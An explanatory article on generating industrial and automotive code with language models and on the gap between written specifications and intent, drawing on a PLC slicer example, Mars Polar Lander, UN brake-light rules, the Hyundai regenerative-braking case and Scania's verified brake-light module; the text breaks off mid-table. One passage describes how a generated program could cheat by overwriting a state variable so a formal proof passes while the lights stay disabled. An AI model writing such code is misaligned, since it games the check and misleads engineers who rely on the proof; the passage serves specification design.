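# Generating industrial code from natural-language requirements with large language models, and the gap between specification and intent

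## How an intention becomes a requirement, a specification and a program

Industrial software runs in vehicles, machine tools, production lines and process plants, where it reads sensors and controls parts such as motors, valves and brakes. Its development usually begins with requirements written in ordinary language, which programmers then turn into code. In the last few years, engineers have begun to give part of this work to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and source code that produce text in reply to a request. Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, reviewed such attempts in the car industry, where a single vehicle has to meet hundreds of thousands of requirements. They found researchers using models to sort requirements, help with compliance with regulations, and write code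 and tests.

Even before language models, a program could meet every written requirement and still do something nobody wanted. *Intent* is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, including what they never wrote down. A *requirement* is a written statement of something the system must do or a condition it must meet. The *specification* is the whole set of written statements, informal or formal, that people judge the program against.

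### From a wish to a line of code

In an invented example, a hinged guard covers the blade of a bread slicer in an industrial bakery. A programmable logic controller (PLC) switches the blade motor on and off. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its control program and sets its outputs.

The bakery's wish is that nobody gets cut. An engineer might write this down as "The machine shall protect operators from the moving blade." This is a *high-level requirement*, which states a purpose without the exact conditions or signals that would meet it. Nobody can program from it directly, since it mentions neither the guard nor the motor. *Low-level requirements* name the states, signals and conditions that the code must respond to:

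- If the guard is open, the controller shall keep the blade motor off.
- When the operator presses start and the guard is shut, the controller shall switch the blade motor on.

(A real slicer would also have a stop button.) A *formal specification* puts such statements into a logical notation with one exact meaning, so that a tool can check a program against them. In linear temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time, the sign □ means "in every state", which here is every cycle of the PLC. The two requirements become:

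□(open ⇒ ¬motor)

□((start ∧ ¬open) ⇒ motor)

A programmer could meet both with a single line:

`motor := NOT open AND (start OR motor);`

The motor runs if the guard is shut and either someone is pressing start or the motor was already running in the previous cycle. Opening the guard stops the blade, and it stays stopped until someone presses start again.

Each step from intention to program involved a decision that the previous step did not contain. For instance, someone decided to treat "the guard is open" as meaning "a hand may be near the blade". If a hand can fit under the closed guard, that decision was a mistake, and every later step contains the same error.

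### Who does which step

Industrial firms commonly draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the customer's wishes to the code, and the right arm runs back up through a series of checks, each opposite the document it tests against. VDA QMC, the quality centre of the German car industry's association, publishes the *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026) for assessing how firms develop vehicle electronics. It covers the whole path. Job titles vary from firm to firm; those below are typical.

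| What people write | Who normally writes it | The check on the opposite arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder requirements | The customer, with requirements engineers | The finished product against its expected use |
| System requirements | Systems engineers | The whole system against the system requirements |
| Software requirements | Requirements or software engineers | The integrated software against the software requirements |
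| Software architecture | Software architects | The components, and their integration, against the architecture |
| Detailed design and code | Programmers | Each unit of code against the detailed design |

A formal specification is no regular stage on this path. For describing how software behaves, VDA QMC suggests natural language or semi-formal diagrams.

The top check in the table is *validation*, which means checking that the specification or the finished system matches the intent. The others are *verification*, which means checking that a program or a larger product meets its specification. In NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification likewise means proving that the product meets each "shall" statement, and validation means showing that it accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it.

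If the stakeholder requirements misstate what the customer wants, the system and software requirements will repeat the error, and every verification step will still pass. Firms keep links between the documents at each level, but VDA QMC warns repeatedly that linking two statements does not make them consistent. Validation is the step that can catch such an error, and firms that leave it until the product is finished find the error late. NASA therefore advises validating in every phase, starting with the earliest studies, while changes of direction are still cheap.

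### How a language model writes code

A language model can take over the bottom step of the left arm, or several steps at once. Petrovic and colleagues call it direct generation when the model turns text straight into code, and indirect generation when it produces an intermediate description that engineers can check before any code exists.

The mechanism is the same in both. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and code. Given the requirements, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, using patterns learned from its training text. The system picks one token, usually with some element of chance, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it reaches a token that marks the end. The output is one text and so, normally, one program. If the requirements allow two different programs, an early token makes one of them more likely, and the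 later tokens follow from it. Current models often write out some reasoning before the code and may raise a question there, but the procedure does not require them to list the possible readings.

Asking a model again often does not reveal the other readings of a requirement. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) used textbook-sized Python tasks whose descriptions contained gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that researchers had deliberately introduced. They had each of three models write ten programs for each task. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all since overtaken by newer ones. Depending on the model and the kind of defect, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs in 50% to 73% of the tasks. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, they behaved identically and none was correct, compared with roughly one task in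 ten with the original descriptions. Results for industrial requirements might be better or worse.

One case hints at the cause. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a program to copy a file from one path to another in Ansible, a language for administering remote computers. The researchers meant a copy within the remote computer, but the request could also mean a copy to or from it. All six models wrote programs that copied the file from the administrator's machine to the remote one, possibly because Ansible's copy command does that by default.

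### The specification gap

An intention, a specification and a program each define a set of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete run of the machine, with all its inputs and outputs cycle by cycle. *I* is the set that the responsible people would accept, *S* is the set that the specification allows, and *P* is the set that the program can produce. Verification establishes that *P* lies within *S*, but trusting the program requires *P* to lie within *I*. Verification establishes both when *S* lies within *I*. The *specification gap* is the difference between *S* and *I*, and an *implementation error* is a behaviour in *P* that falls outside *S*.

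*S* can be too loose. Here is a shorter program for the slicer:

`motor := NOT open;`

The program meets both formulas. The motor is off whenever the guard is open, and it is on whenever someone presses start with the guard shut. But the program also starts the blade as soon as a cleaner closes the guard, without anyone pressing start, perhaps while a colleague is reaching in from the other side. This behaviour is in *S* but not in *I*, because nobody wrote that the blade must wait for the start button.

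*S* can also be wrong because it forbids something people want. Suppose the engineer had written "If the guard is open, the controller shall keep all motors off", and one of the motors drives the fan that draws flour dust out of the housing. The bakery wants that fan running while someone cleans. Every program that satisfies the specification stops the fan when the guard opens, so its behaviour then falls outside *I*. A program that keeps the fan running fails verification, even though it does what the bakery wants.

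Checking *P* against *S* cannot reveal either fault, because *I* is not an input to the check. In the fan example, the failed check will probably even mislead an engineer into changing the program, although the fault lies elsewhere.

Councilman and colleagues give a similar account, using sets of programs instead of behaviours. They stress that no tool can test whether a program belongs to the acceptable set, since only the user knows what is in it. They also expect the set of programs that meet the specification to contain all the acceptable ones, which assumes that a specification may be too loose but never wrong. That assumption is reasonable when the description is good and its translation into logic is faithful, but the fan example would violate it.

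Loose specifications are hard to spot. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

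### Testing, static analysis and proof

Engineers can check a program in several ways. *Testing* runs it on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Testing takes little effort and works for almost any software, but it covers finitely many cases, so the program may still fail on an untested input. *Static analysis* uses a tool to examine the code without running it. The tool looks for faults, such as reading a variable before setting it, or for breaches of a coding standard, such as the MISRA rules common in the car industry. Most of these faults would be faults in any program, so the tool needs little information about what this one is for.

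*Deductive verification* is the most demanding of the three. A tool derives logical conditions from the code and a formal specification, then tries to prove each one, usually with an automatic solver. If it proves them all, the program meets the specification for all possible inputs. Researchers applied this method to a brake-light module that language models had written for Scania trucks.

The shorter slicer program would pass such a proof, and the proof would be sound. A test is more likely to expose the problem, because the tester watches the machine run, while someone checking the proof sees only "all conditions proved" on a screen. A tester who shuts the guard and sees the blade start will probably object, even without a requirement to cite, because they have some idea of what the machine is meant to do.

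### Ambiguity and underspecification in industry

The slicer's start requirement contains an *ambiguity*, because it has two plausible readings that lead to programs with different behaviour. "When the operator presses start" can mean that pressing start is enough to run the motor, or that it is both enough and necessary. The formula above follows the first, weaker reading. The second also forbids the blade from restarting by itself.

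Practising engineers disagree about what a conditional requirement means when its condition does not occur. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 people who work with requirements to interpret twelve conditional sentences. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% were that the sentence leaves this case open and 46.9% that the consequence must not occur. Answers were split even on four sentences about a familiar subject, an automatic car door, taken from a Mercedes-Benz document, with 54.3% treating the condition as necessary and 45% not. Most respondents agreed that "while" means at the same time, but they were divided over whether "when" means at the same time, immediately afterwards or at some later point. Nearly all of them worked in Germany and read English as a second language, so the exact percentages may not carry over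 to other groups, though many industrial requirements have such readers. The researchers advise also writing down what should happen when the condition does not occur.

*Underspecification*, the other common defect, occurs when a requirement leaves out information needed to choose between different behaviours. One example is the software of Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown and shut down the engines. Engineers knew from tests that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the ground. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, the software was required to ignore such events, but the requirement did not describe them, and the software designers failed to account for them properly. However, according to the inquiry's testimony, in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent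 Assessment Team*, no software requirement existed to clear false signals before using the sensor data.

A review board found that Mars Polar Lander's software accepted a signal as touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The board concluded that the engines probably stopped 40 metres up, as soon as the software began to use the sensor data, and that the lander hit the surface at about 22 metres per second, though no flight data exist to confirm this. The checks were unlikely to catch the fault because neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying immunity to transient signals, according to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001). One system test might have revealed the fault by chance, but technicians ran it with wrongly wired sensors and did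 not repeat it.

### What human programmers add

Programmers have usually filled gaps of this kind without remark, though the people who wrote the lander's software did not. A programmer who has worked around machinery knows that a blade must not start by itself and writes the longer line of code even though no requirement specifies it. One who is unsure about the fan asks. According to Lahiri, human developers resolve ambiguities through domain knowledge and conversation, while language models rely on statistical patterns with no grounding in what the particular user wants.

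That is slightly overstated, because training text contains a lot of domain knowledge. Motor controls of that form are common in textbooks, so a good model would quite likely write the longer line too. But the model lacks facts that were never in the text it has seen, such as the dust in this bakery or last year's near miss, unless somebody includes them in the request. The lander's designers were in much the same position. The knowledge about the false signals existed, but it did not reach them in a form they acted on.

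Nobody seems to have measured how often programmers make such repairs, but the survey by Fischbach and colleagues offers an indirect hint. Engineers split almost evenly over what "if" means, yet most car doors work, so something besides the text must be settling the question, such as habit, conversation or a tester's complaint. Little of this gets written back into the requirements, so documents that a firm has used successfully for years are probably less complete than they look.

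## A brake-light regulation and the electric cars that slowed without showing brake lights

Most firms keep their requirements private, so outsiders rarely see how complete they are. Vehicle regulations are easier to study because the committees that write them publish their drafts. In one case, which did not involve language models, regulators had to correct a short paragraph about brake lights several times between 2008 and 2022. Near the end of that period, the people who approve cars still disagreed about what the paragraph meant.

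The paragraph is part of UN Regulation 13-H, which covers the brakes of passenger cars and light vans. In 2021 the regulation had 52 contracting parties, mostly countries, but not the United States. Governments agree on such rules in a forum run by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. Carmakers take part through their international association, OICA.

Pressing the brake pedal must trigger a signal that lights the stop lamps, the regulation's term for brake lights. *Regenerative braking* complicates this. In this kind of braking, an electric car's motor works as a generator, slowing the car while charging the battery. It can begin as soon as the driver eases off the accelerator, even if the driver never touches the brake pedal.

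### Fourteen years of repairs

In 2008 the regulation did not allow brake lights to come on for regenerative braking caused by releasing the accelerator. That probably seemed natural at the time, because a petrol car also slows a little when the driver lifts off, and its brake lights stay dark. But OICA's *Proposal for draft amendments to Regulation No. 13-H* (2008) pointed out that regenerative braking could slow a car harder than most engines and gearboxes do. Like the bakery rule that stopped the dust fan, the unchanged ban had become too strict, because it kept the lights dark on cars that were braking noticeably.

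OICA proposed that regenerative braking "may" light the brake lights, but only at decelerations of 0.7 m/s² or more. A car slowing at 0.7 m/s² loses 2.5 km/h every second, which OICA considered typical of a conventional engine and gearbox. The proposal lifted the ban, but a car that never lit its brake lights under regenerative braking would still have complied.

The next draft dealt with flicker, which occurs when the lamps switch on and off at the same deceleration and a car hovers around that value. OICA's *Proposal for amendments to Regulation No. 13* (2009) therefore allowed the lamps to come on only above 1.3 m/s² and required them to go out by the time the deceleration fell below 0.7 m/s². The wording, which OICA wanted in both braking regulations, still left lighting the lamps optional.

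That changed with OICA's *Proposal for amendment to Regulation No. 13-H* (November 2009), which made the signal compulsory above 1.3 m/s². OICA noted that this turned a prohibition into an obligation, and asked that makers get 36 months to adapt. Unusually, the proposal also states the intent, which is that the lamps should show when a vehicle is braking without coming on so often that they make traffic less safe. As evidence for the two thresholds, OICA plotted how fast an unladen diesel car slows in each gear when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Its deceleration was always below 1.3 m/s² and nearly always below 0.7 m/s².

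These thresholds became part of the regulation, and a new fault appeared. A car coasting to a stop under regenerative braking usually slows more gently towards the end. Once its deceleration fell below 0.7 m/s², its brake lamps had to go out, just as the car was about to stop in front of the traffic behind. According to a meeting note on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, one suggestion was to keep the lamps on if the car had been slowing continuously since it passed the higher threshold. In a related discussion recorded on the site, some delegates worried about the lamps lighting unnecessarily. The Netherlands recalled that regulators had specifically wanted to keep engine drag from lighting the lamps, and Canada warned that frequent lighting would make them less meaningful.

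Two supplements in 2021 aimed to make brake lights work the same way across kinds of braking, and according to GlobalAutoRegs no party voted against either. The text now treats regenerative braking together with automatic braking, such as the emergency braking that UN Regulation 152 covers. But in September 2021, shortly after the vote on the second supplement, carmakers and their suppliers asked for clarification on when the signal had to come on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they were too late to change the document because the UN's lawyers were already notifying the parties of it.

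The industry tried again in December. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2021) explains that approval authorities, and the technical services that test cars for them, had interpreted the paragraph differently. An accompanying paper dealt with the phrase "deceleration demand". The resulting supplement took effect in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

| Wording | Up to 0.7 m/s² | 0.7 to 1.3 m/s² | Above 1.3 m/s² | Once the lamps are on |
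|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposals | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | (never on) |
| OICA, July 2008 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Must go out below 0.7 |
| OICA, July 2009 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Must go out below 0.7 |
| OICA, November 2009 | Forbidden | Allowed | Required | Must go out below 0.7 |
| In force from January 2023 | Allowed | Allowed | Required | May go out below 1.3, or below the value at which they came on if that is lower |

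The last row repairs the fault of the car coasting to a stop, though only halfway. A maker may now leave the lamps on until the car stands still, but may also still switch them off shortly before. (A newer version of the regulation took effect in June 2025. Its stated purpose is to accommodate brakes that run on stored electrical energy.)

### The paragraph as a program

Paragraph 5.2.22 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) translates roughly into the pseudocode below. The program runs many times a second. The variable `start` holds the demand at the moment the lamps came on, and each letter marks a decision the programmer has to make.

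```
demand := deceleration from regenerative or automatic braking     A
          (5.2.22.2), leaving out selective braking and
          functions not meant to slow the car (5.2.22.3)          B

if the driver activates the service brakes:  lamp := ON           C  (5.2.22.1)
else if demand = 0:                          lamp := OFF          D  (5.2.22.4)
else if the car is at a standstill:          lamp := ON or OFF    E  (5.2.22.2)
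else if demand > 1.3:                        lamp := ON              (5.2.22.2)
else if lamp was OFF:                        lamp := ON or OFF    F  (5.2.22.2)
else if demand < min(1.3, start):            lamp := ON or OFF    G  (5.2.22.2)
else:                                        lamp := ON              (5.2.22.2)

keep the lamp from flickering                                     H  (5.2.22.2)
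```

- A: Which deceleration counts? The thresholds refer to "deceleration by" the braking, while the rule for keeping the lamps on refers to a "deceleration demand". A programmer could use what the car's computer asks of the motor, what the motor delivers, or how fast the whole car is losing speed.
- B: Selective braking means braking single wheels to change how the car behaves, for instance to steady it, and it must not light the lamps. Neither must functions whose "primary intention" is something other than slowing down, such as wiping the brake discs clean. A footnote adds that selective braking may turn into automatic braking partway through, and the programmer has to decide when that has happened.
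- C: Some regenerative systems are legally part of the service brakes, the ordinary brakes that the pedal operates. If easing off the accelerator in such a car counts as activating the service brakes, the lamps must come on at any deceleration and the thresholds are pointless. Most readers would let the more specific clause win, but the text has no sentence to that effect.
- D: The lamps must not come on when only engine drag, air, rolling resistance or the slope is slowing the car. No clause covers a car that has stopped braking and now holds its speed or accelerates. A program that left the lamps on then would conflict only with the definition of the signal, as one "indicating brake activation".
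- E: Speed sensors are unreliable near zero, so someone has to choose a speed that counts as standing still.
- F: At or below 1.3 m/s² the lamps may come on at any point or never.
- G: Once the demand has fallen far enough, the lamps may go out at once, later, or only when the demand ends. A program that lights them early also has to keep them on down to a lower value.
- H: The maker must take an "appropriate measure" against flicker. The text offers three examples, namely separate thresholds for on and off, averaging, and a time delay, but gives no figures for any of them. Averaging or a delay may also postpone the first warning.

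The freedom in F and G is deliberate. In 2009 OICA explained that a loaded van can weigh two and a half times as much as an empty one, so no single threshold suits every case and makers need some flexibility. A and C look more like accidents. The regulation does not label the two kinds, so a programmer or language model without the drafting history must guess which is which.

Under another footnote, the vehicle manufacturer confirms at approval that the car meets the thresholds. So the firm that chose how to read the paragraph is normally also the one that confirms the car complies with it.

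### Two compliant programs and one slowing car

In this invented example, a driver approaches a red light at 50 km/h and gradually eases off the accelerator. Two programs, Early and Late, control the brake lights differently. Early switches them on when the demanded deceleration rises above 0.7 m/s² and off when it falls below 0.4. Late uses thresholds of 1.3 and 1.0. Both leave a gap of 0.3 m/s² between the thresholds to prevent flicker. In the table, each demand applies for the following second, and the car slows at exactly the demanded rate.

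| Time (s) | Demand (m/s²) | Speed (km/h) | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50 | off | off |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | off | off |
| 2 | 0.9 | 48 | **on** | off |
| 3 | 1.2 | 45 | on | off |
| 4 | 1.2 | 41 | on | off |
| 5 | 1.5 | 36 | on | **on** |
| 6 | 1.6 | 31 | on | on |
| 7 | 1.2 | 25 | on | on |
| 8 | 0.9 | 21 | on | **off** |
| 9 | 0.6 | 18 | on | off |
| 10 | 0.3 | 15 | **off** | off |

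Early's brake lamps warn the driver behind three seconds sooner than Late's. In that time the car slows by about 12 km/h and travels about 35 metres. Early's lamps stay on for eight seconds in total, and Late's for three.

Both programs comply. Early's lamps came on at 0.9 m/s², so they may go out at any demand below that, and they go out at 0.3. Late's came on at 1.5, so they may go out below 1.3, and they go out at 0.9. Either program could be formally proved to satisfy the paragraph, and either would pass a test whose expected results came from the paragraph alone.

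If the driver had eased off a little less, so that the demand never rose above 1.3 m/s², Late would never have lit the lamps. At a constant 1.3 m/s², a car takes more than 21 seconds to stop from 100 km/h, and the regulation allows its lamps to stay dark all that time. It is hard to tell whether the regulation's drafters would accept such a car. They wanted the lamps to show when a vehicle is braking, as this one clearly is, but they also wanted to leave makers some freedom in this range.

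### On a hill

Choice A matters most on slopes. On a 5% gradient gravity changes a car's speed by about 0.5 m/s every second. Suppose that Late exists in two versions. One reads the deceleration that the car demands from its motor, and the other works out the deceleration of the whole car from the speed of its wheels. (The figures leave out air and rolling resistance.)

Going uphill with a demand of 1.0 m/s², the car slows at about 1.5 m/s², and only the wheel-speed version lights the lamps. Going downhill with a demand of 1.6 m/s², the car slows at 1.1 m/s², and only the demand version lights them.

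The words "deceleration by" regenerative braking favour the demand version, or at least one that counts only the motor's share. The clause on slopes does not settle the question, because it covers only a car that slows "solely" through such effects, and here the motor is braking too. If only the motor's braking counts, the wheel-speed version breaks the rule downhill but complies uphill, where the lamps may light at a demand of 1.0 m/s². If the whole car's deceleration counts, the demand version breaks the rule uphill. A cautious programmer could satisfy both readings by lighting the lamps whenever either figure exceeds 1.3 m/s² and there is some braking demand.

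Even "measured deceleration" has more than one meaning. Deceleration calculated from wheel speed includes the effect of gravity along the slope, but an accelerometer fixed to the car does not register it, so on the same hill the accelerometer would report roughly 1.0 m/s² going up and 1.6 going down, close to the demand. "Demand" is also ambiguous. On a 15% descent, the motor has to brake at nearly 1.5 m/s² just to hold a steady speed. If demand means braking effort, the lamps must come on even though the car is not slowing, but if it means the loss of speed the driver wants, there is no demand.

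### The Hyundai, Genesis and Kia cars

In 2023 American drivers learned that some electric cars could slow almost to a stop without their brake lights coming on. The YouTube channel Technology Connections filmed a Hyundai Ioniq 5 doing this from 60 mph (97 km/h), and according to Kelley Blue Book's *Not Exactly a Recall* the lights came on only once the car had stopped. Carscoops' *Beware, Some EV Brake Lights Won't Illuminate During Regenerative Braking* reported that the video drew more than two million views and the attention of Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products.

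The cars were in *one-pedal driving* mode, in which regenerative braking is strong enough to stop the car. Drivers often keep a little pressure on the accelerator to slow down smoothly. In the affected cars, the brake lights stayed off until the driver fully released the accelerator, no matter how hard the motor was braking.

Consumer Reports tested 24 electric cars from its own fleet, according to WhichCar, and found the fault in five Hyundai group models: the Hyundai Ioniq 5, the Genesis GV60 and Electrified GV70, and the Kia EV6 and Niro EV. Hyundai's newer Ioniq 6 lit its brake lights consistently. Consumer Reports advised owners of the affected cars to use only the two weaker levels of regenerative braking until the makers fixed the problem. The television station KIRO 7 reported that the problem affected about 101,000 vehicles.

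Boston 25 News reported in *Consumer Reports warns of brake light concerns with certain electric vehicles* that one car in a test run slowed from 30 mph to 2 mph over nine seconds before its brake lights came on, an average deceleration of about 1.4 m/s². Most electric cars in the tests turned on their brake lights at roughly 0.1 g, or 1 m/s², according to a summary on the Sacramento Injury Attorneys Blog.

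Autoblog repeated the experiment with a Kia Niro EV and a Genesis Electrified GV70. As each car slowed from 40 mph, its brake lights stayed off until about 3 mph, when the driver had to release the accelerator fully to stop. The tester, who owned the Kia, agreed that the lights should come on but rejected Consumer Reports' description of the braking as rapid. He said it was only slightly stronger than changing down a gear in a manual car and that a driver had to try to achieve it, though he admitted that he probably did so quite often. OICA's diesel car gives both sides some support. Its deceleration never reached 1.3 m/s² in any gear, so 1.4 m/s² is more than following drivers would expect from engine drag, but not much more.

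According to Green Car Reports, Consumer Reports also found that the brake lamps on Mercedes-Benz's electric cars, in the strongest regenerative mode, went out at about 5 mph, as the braking eased off for a smooth stop, and came on again some 15 seconds later. Mercedes replied that the lamps complied with regulations, which did not require them in a stationary car with the brake pedal untouched. That reply does not address the last few metres before the stop, when the car was still moving. However, the UN thresholds of 2009 required the lamps to switch off there, and the 2023 text still allows it. Mercedes may have used the same logic in every market, although its reply does not confirm this.

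### Which rule applied

Consumer Reports tested cars sold in the United States, where UN Regulation 13-H does not apply. The US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, required brake lights to come on "upon application of the service brakes". Green Car Reports takes service brakes to mean the friction brakes, and explains that the standard neither required nor prohibited brake lights when a car slowed by other means. On that reading, the Hyundai, Genesis and Kia cars complied.

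In 1998 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issues the standard, wrote that the purpose of stop lamps is to tell following drivers that the driver ahead has deliberately applied the brakes. It added that the lamps do not come on every time a vehicle slows, for example when the driver quickly takes a foot off the accelerator. NHTSA's letter *Request for Interpretation of S5.5.4, FMVSS No. 108* quotes a definition from the industry standards behind the rule, in which stop lamps show the operator's intention "to stop or diminish speed by braking".

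For decades, a driver who intended to slow down by braking pressed the brake pedal, so brake lights that followed the rule's wording also served its purpose. In one-pedal driving, a driver who eases off the accelerator to stop at a red light still has that intention but never applies the service brakes in Green Car Reports' sense. The same change in how cars brake had made the American rule too loose and the UN rule of 2008 too strict.

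There is no evidence that Hyundai's programmers misread a requirement, though a misreading could have led to the logic that Consumer Reports found. UN drafts refer to a retarding force "upon release of the accelerator control", and a programmer might have taken "release" to mean complete release. For American cars, however, the programmers had no threshold to misread, and they may have had reason for caution. In another letter, about a different device, NHTSA explained that stop lamps must go out when the driver releases the service brakes and may not stay on for any length of time without the brakes applied. An engineer who applied that explanation to regenerative braking would have kept the lamps off as often as possible.

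The UN rule would have required the car in the nine-second run to light its brake lights at some point, because its average deceleration was above 1.3 m/s². The European versions may have run different software, so this does not show that they were illegal.

### The software update

Hyundai announced free updates, starting in July 2023, for about 56,000 cars already on the road, covering the Ioniq 5 and three Genesis models. It told Autoblog that the brake lights would now come on whenever deceleration exceeded about 0.13 g, regardless of the accelerator pedal's position. Kelley Blue Book pointed out that this was not a formal recall, because Hyundai had acted before regulators did. Kia at first replied only that it was "evaluating the matter", but the carmakers later told KIRO 7 that updates would turn the lights on earlier.

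The new threshold of 0.13 g is 1.28 m/s², just below the deceleration at which the UN rule makes brake lights compulsory. Hyundai may well have taken it from that rule. If so, the missing requirement came from a regulation that has no force in the United States. Most other electric cars in Consumer Reports' tests lit their brake lights at slightly lower decelerations, so an updated car slowing at 0.12 g may still show no brake lights when a competitor's car would.

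As a new requirement, Hyundai's description also leaves open whether "deceleration" is measured or demanded. NHTSA had faced this question too, in a reply to an inventor who had designed a device that lit the stop lamps according to how fast the vehicle was losing speed. The agency noted that on an uphill road the device would light them even if the driver had not meant to slow down.

By October 2023 the update also covered the Ioniq 6, according to Hyundai's *VCU UPDATE AND OWNER'S MANUAL SUPPLEMENT (CAMPAIGN 9A1)* (2023). Consumer Reports had found that this model's brake lights worked properly, so Hyundai's engineers apparently still saw something to change in its brake-light logic.

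The update changed those cars but not Standard 108. The Transportation Safety Equipment Institute, an American trade group, has since asked NHTSA to study the matter, rewrite the standard before 2027, and require manufacturers to comply from September 2029. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the group says there is no standard practice for when, or whether, stop lamps should come on if a vehicle slows without the driver pressing the brake pedal.

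## A truck maker's brake-light module written by language models

Programmers had to choose between several readings of the UN's brake-light paragraph. Researchers at Scania, a Swedish maker of heavy trucks and buses, have given language models a similar programming task. They used requirements and code from real trucks and checked the models' programs by deductive verification.

Scania had tried such proofs before language models could write useful code. In 2017, *Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code*, by Gurov, Lidström and colleagues, described translating the requirements of one safety-critical module into logic and verifying its C code. The main motive, according to Nyberg (2018), was the stricter safety requirements that self-driving trucks and trucks driving in close convoy would have to meet. In November 2023 Scania, the Stockholm university KTH and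 the research centre AI Sweden began a three-year project to combine proof with code from language models. One aim, according to AI Sweden's *FormAI*, was to find ways to derive the formal requirements that the proofs need.

### One requirement at three levels

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) proposed a method called spec2code. A language model writes a program from a specification, and tools such as a compiler and a verifier then either reject it or return it to the model with comments. The first trial did not include this feedback. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but its requirements are still instructive.

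The researchers took three modules from Scania's repository: a warning for low steering fluid, the control of the brake lights, and a backup for the power steering. The brake-light module has about 400 lines of C. A small computer in the truck runs it every 10 milliseconds to read inputs, determine what the lamps should do and write outputs. Its specification had one high-level requirement, 17 low-level ones and 17 formal ones that the researchers derived by hand from the text.

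The high-level requirement is that, on a brake light request, "the truck lights shall be activated". One of the low-level requirements is that the brake lights "should be enabled" if two conditions hold. The truck's operational state must be normal or an emergency with limited functionality, and the supply voltage must not be low. In ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs, the low-level requirement becomes the following (with shortened names):

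```
(state == NORMAL || state == EMERGENCY_LIMITED) && voltage != LOW
    ==> enabled == TRUE
```

Here `||` means "or", `&&` means "and", and `==>` means "implies".

The high-level sentence gives the purpose and the event that triggers the lights, but doesn't specify which lights. In the researchers' printed prompt template, the same requirement covers "the truck and trailer lights", so a program that didn't turn on the trailer lights would satisfy the high-level sentence but not the template.

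The low-level sentence adds the operational state and the voltage, which nobody could deduce from the sentence above it. But it no longer mentions the request. Some other requirement has to connect "enabled" with a lit lamp.

The formal clause adds almost no new facts, but it allows only one reading of those already stated. The voltage condition applies to both operational states, not just to the emergency. "Should", which in many standards marks only a recommendation, becomes an obligation. "If" becomes a one-way implication, the reading that about half of the engineers in the survey by Fischbach and colleagues would have chosen.

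### A lamp that never goes out

An ACSL contract is written in special comments next to a C function. Its `requires` clauses state what must hold when the function starts, its `assigns` clause lists the memory that the function may change, and its `ensures` clauses state what must hold when it ends. Frama-C, an open-source tool for analysing C programs, checks the code against the contract with a component called WP. WP starts from the condition that must hold at the end and works backwards, computing what must have been true before each statement. For an assignment, it replaces the variable in the condition with the assigned expression. If the `requires` clauses imply the condition computed for the start of the function, the code meets the contract.

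Suppose that the clause above were the whole contract, and that a model wrote this function body:

`enabled = TRUE;`

Let *ready* stand for the condition on the left of the arrow. The tool has to prove the first line below, and working back through the assignment turns it into the second:

ready ⇒ enabled = TRUE

ready ⇒ TRUE = TRUE

The second line holds for any state and voltage. The proof succeeds even though the brake lights are permanently enabled, which would leave a following driver unable to tell when the truck was braking. The high-level sentence would not rule out permanently lit lights either, because it also specifies only when the lights must be on.

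A second clause excludes this program:

¬ready ⇒ enabled = FALSE

After the same substitution, the tool has to prove that *ready* is always true. The proof fails because *ready* can be false. Together, the two clauses are equivalent to *ready* ⇔ *enabled*.

A program could also cheat by overwriting the operational state in the clause, which is an ordinary variable in the generated programs. If it set the variable to some third state in every cycle, *ready* would never be true, and the program could leave the brake lights disabled permanently. Preventing this requires a clause that ties the variable to the module's input.

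The module's other 16 formal clauses may well rule out both programs, so this is no evidence of a fault in Scania's specification. It is also not obvious that Scania would want the second clause. If the lamps can only light while they are enabled, the clause keeps them dark when a driver brakes with a low supply voltage, whereas the high-level sentence requires them to light on request, without exceptions. The low-level requirement may be meant as an exception to the high-level one, for example to save power for something more important. Somebody at Scania presumably knows whether it is, but we can't determine that by logic.

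### Thirteen of 26, 39 of 40, 30 of 30

Patil and colleagues tried all seven combinations of the three kinds of requirement with each model and each module, for a total of 42 attempts. The prompt also contained the module's header and a list of its variables, so even a model given only the high-level sentence had names such as `gh_supplyVoltageLevel`, but no instructions for using them. The prompt instructed the model not to explain or comment on its code, so the output had no place to note a gap.

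GPT-4-turbo's brake-light programs all compiled, with these results:

| What the model received | Proof goals proved | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| High-level text | 13 of 26 | 21 |
| Low-level text | 39 of 40 | 48 |
| High- and low-level text | 30 of 30 | 32 |
| Formal clauses | 41 of 50 | 48 |
| Formal clauses and high-level text | 41 of 52 | 30 |
| Formal clauses and low-level text | 39 of 40 | 65 |
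| All three | 40 of 52 | 64 |

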